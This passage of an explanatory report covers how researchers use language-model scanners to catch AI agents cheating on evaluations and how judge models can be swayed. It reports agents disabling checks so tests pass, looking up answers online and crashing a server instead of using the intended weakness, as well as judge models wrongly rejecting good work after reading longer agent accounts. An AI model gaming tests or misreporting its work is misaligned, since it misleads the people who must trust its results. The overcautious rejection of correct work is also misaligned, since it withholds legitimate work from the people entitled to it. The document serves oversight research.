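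The institute first scanned whole transcripts but got more reliable results when GPT-4.1 read one message at a time. That method suits statements that appear in a single message, but it could not have found the missing test in the shop run, because no single message shows the omission. GPT-4.1 read the agents' commentary but not their tool calls, and staff only spot-checked its answers. Scanning ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 per question.

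The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives lower bounds on the share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

| Test | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
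| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity, internal version) | Crashed the server instead of using the assigned weakness | 4.8% |

Spot checks would usually miss behaviour this rare. If it appeared in 0.1% of transcripts, a person who read 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat and an "other" category. They gave message numbers, reasons and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average confidence was at least 5.

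CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" model reviewers, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases a model misses. The models did better once CAISI told them whether the agent had succeeded and what the intended solution was. For the shop run, reviewers could similarly be given the developer's original request and a list of the expected steps.

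Scanning can also reveal faults in a test. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They had language models judge whether answers marked as failures deserved a pass, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors, such as ambiguous instructions or answers counted as correct despite breaking the airline's policy. On the remaining tasks, the average rate of success on all five attempts was 40.0%, compared with 20.8% for the whole test.

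GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. This is their answer to the objection that model judges must themselves be judged. The argument is good for narrow questions but weaker for open-ended summaries, where the model must decide what matters.

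### Checking the scanner

Researchers need to check a scanner against human judgement. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on the experience of several institutes. Researchers define their purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results.

In their worked example, the researchers looked for refusals in 400 attempts at Cybench tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because models refused in different ways. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its F1 score for detecting whether there was a refusal was 0.998 out of 1, and it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the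 scanning model, so it isn't clear which one produced these scores.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers supplied the correct labels. After seeing the results, the researchers changed the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same labels again. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing a final version on transcripts not used to refine it. A scanner's score on refusals is also weak evidence of how well it would find skipped safeguards, especially as the model judge in the study of agents' final reports was far too lenient.

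Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes flag things that are clearly not in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite lines reduces this error. Citations don't show what a scanner missed, so the researchers also advise people to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. Models, like people, tend to miss more in very long transcripts.

The phrasing of a question can also produce a false finding. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to describe a difference even if none exists. It is safer to ask how many times the agent ran the tests in each run, then compare the numbers.

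### When a longer account makes a model reject good work

Some teams have a model accept or reject an agent's work before a person sees it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether the agent's account of its work changes these verdicts. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and each of these came with a customer review that showed the violation.

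The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and what the models read about the assistant's method. Some read no account, and others read a short list of steps or a detailed check of each requirement. In a fourth version, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke. The table gives the results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

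| Account of the work | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Here a "yes" is a rejection, so a more negative c means the models rejected more readily. Longer accounts led them to wrongly reject far more good work but did not make them miss errors. Their ability to tell good work from bad, d′, hardly changed.

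Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model's confidence did not help identify its wrong rejections, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

About 60% of the wrong rejections cited the missing restaurant names. Adding the names cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds, but three of the five models still rejected more good work as the account grew longer. About half of the remaining wrong rejections treated a requirement as broken only because no review confirmed it.

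Chen and colleagues suggest labelling evidence clearly and shortening or removing the account before it reaches a model that reacts this way. For an agent's transcript, that could mean labelling each line as log, commentary or report, and having the model judge the commands and results without the agent's claims about them.

The researchers calculated that the extra caution from a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. An emptied customer database could easily do that much harm, but every false alarm gives a human reviewer another transcript to read.

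No people judged these recommendations, so the results don't show how a longer account affects human reviewers. The models were also given evidence against every wrong recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether a convincing account can hide an omission like the one in the shop run.
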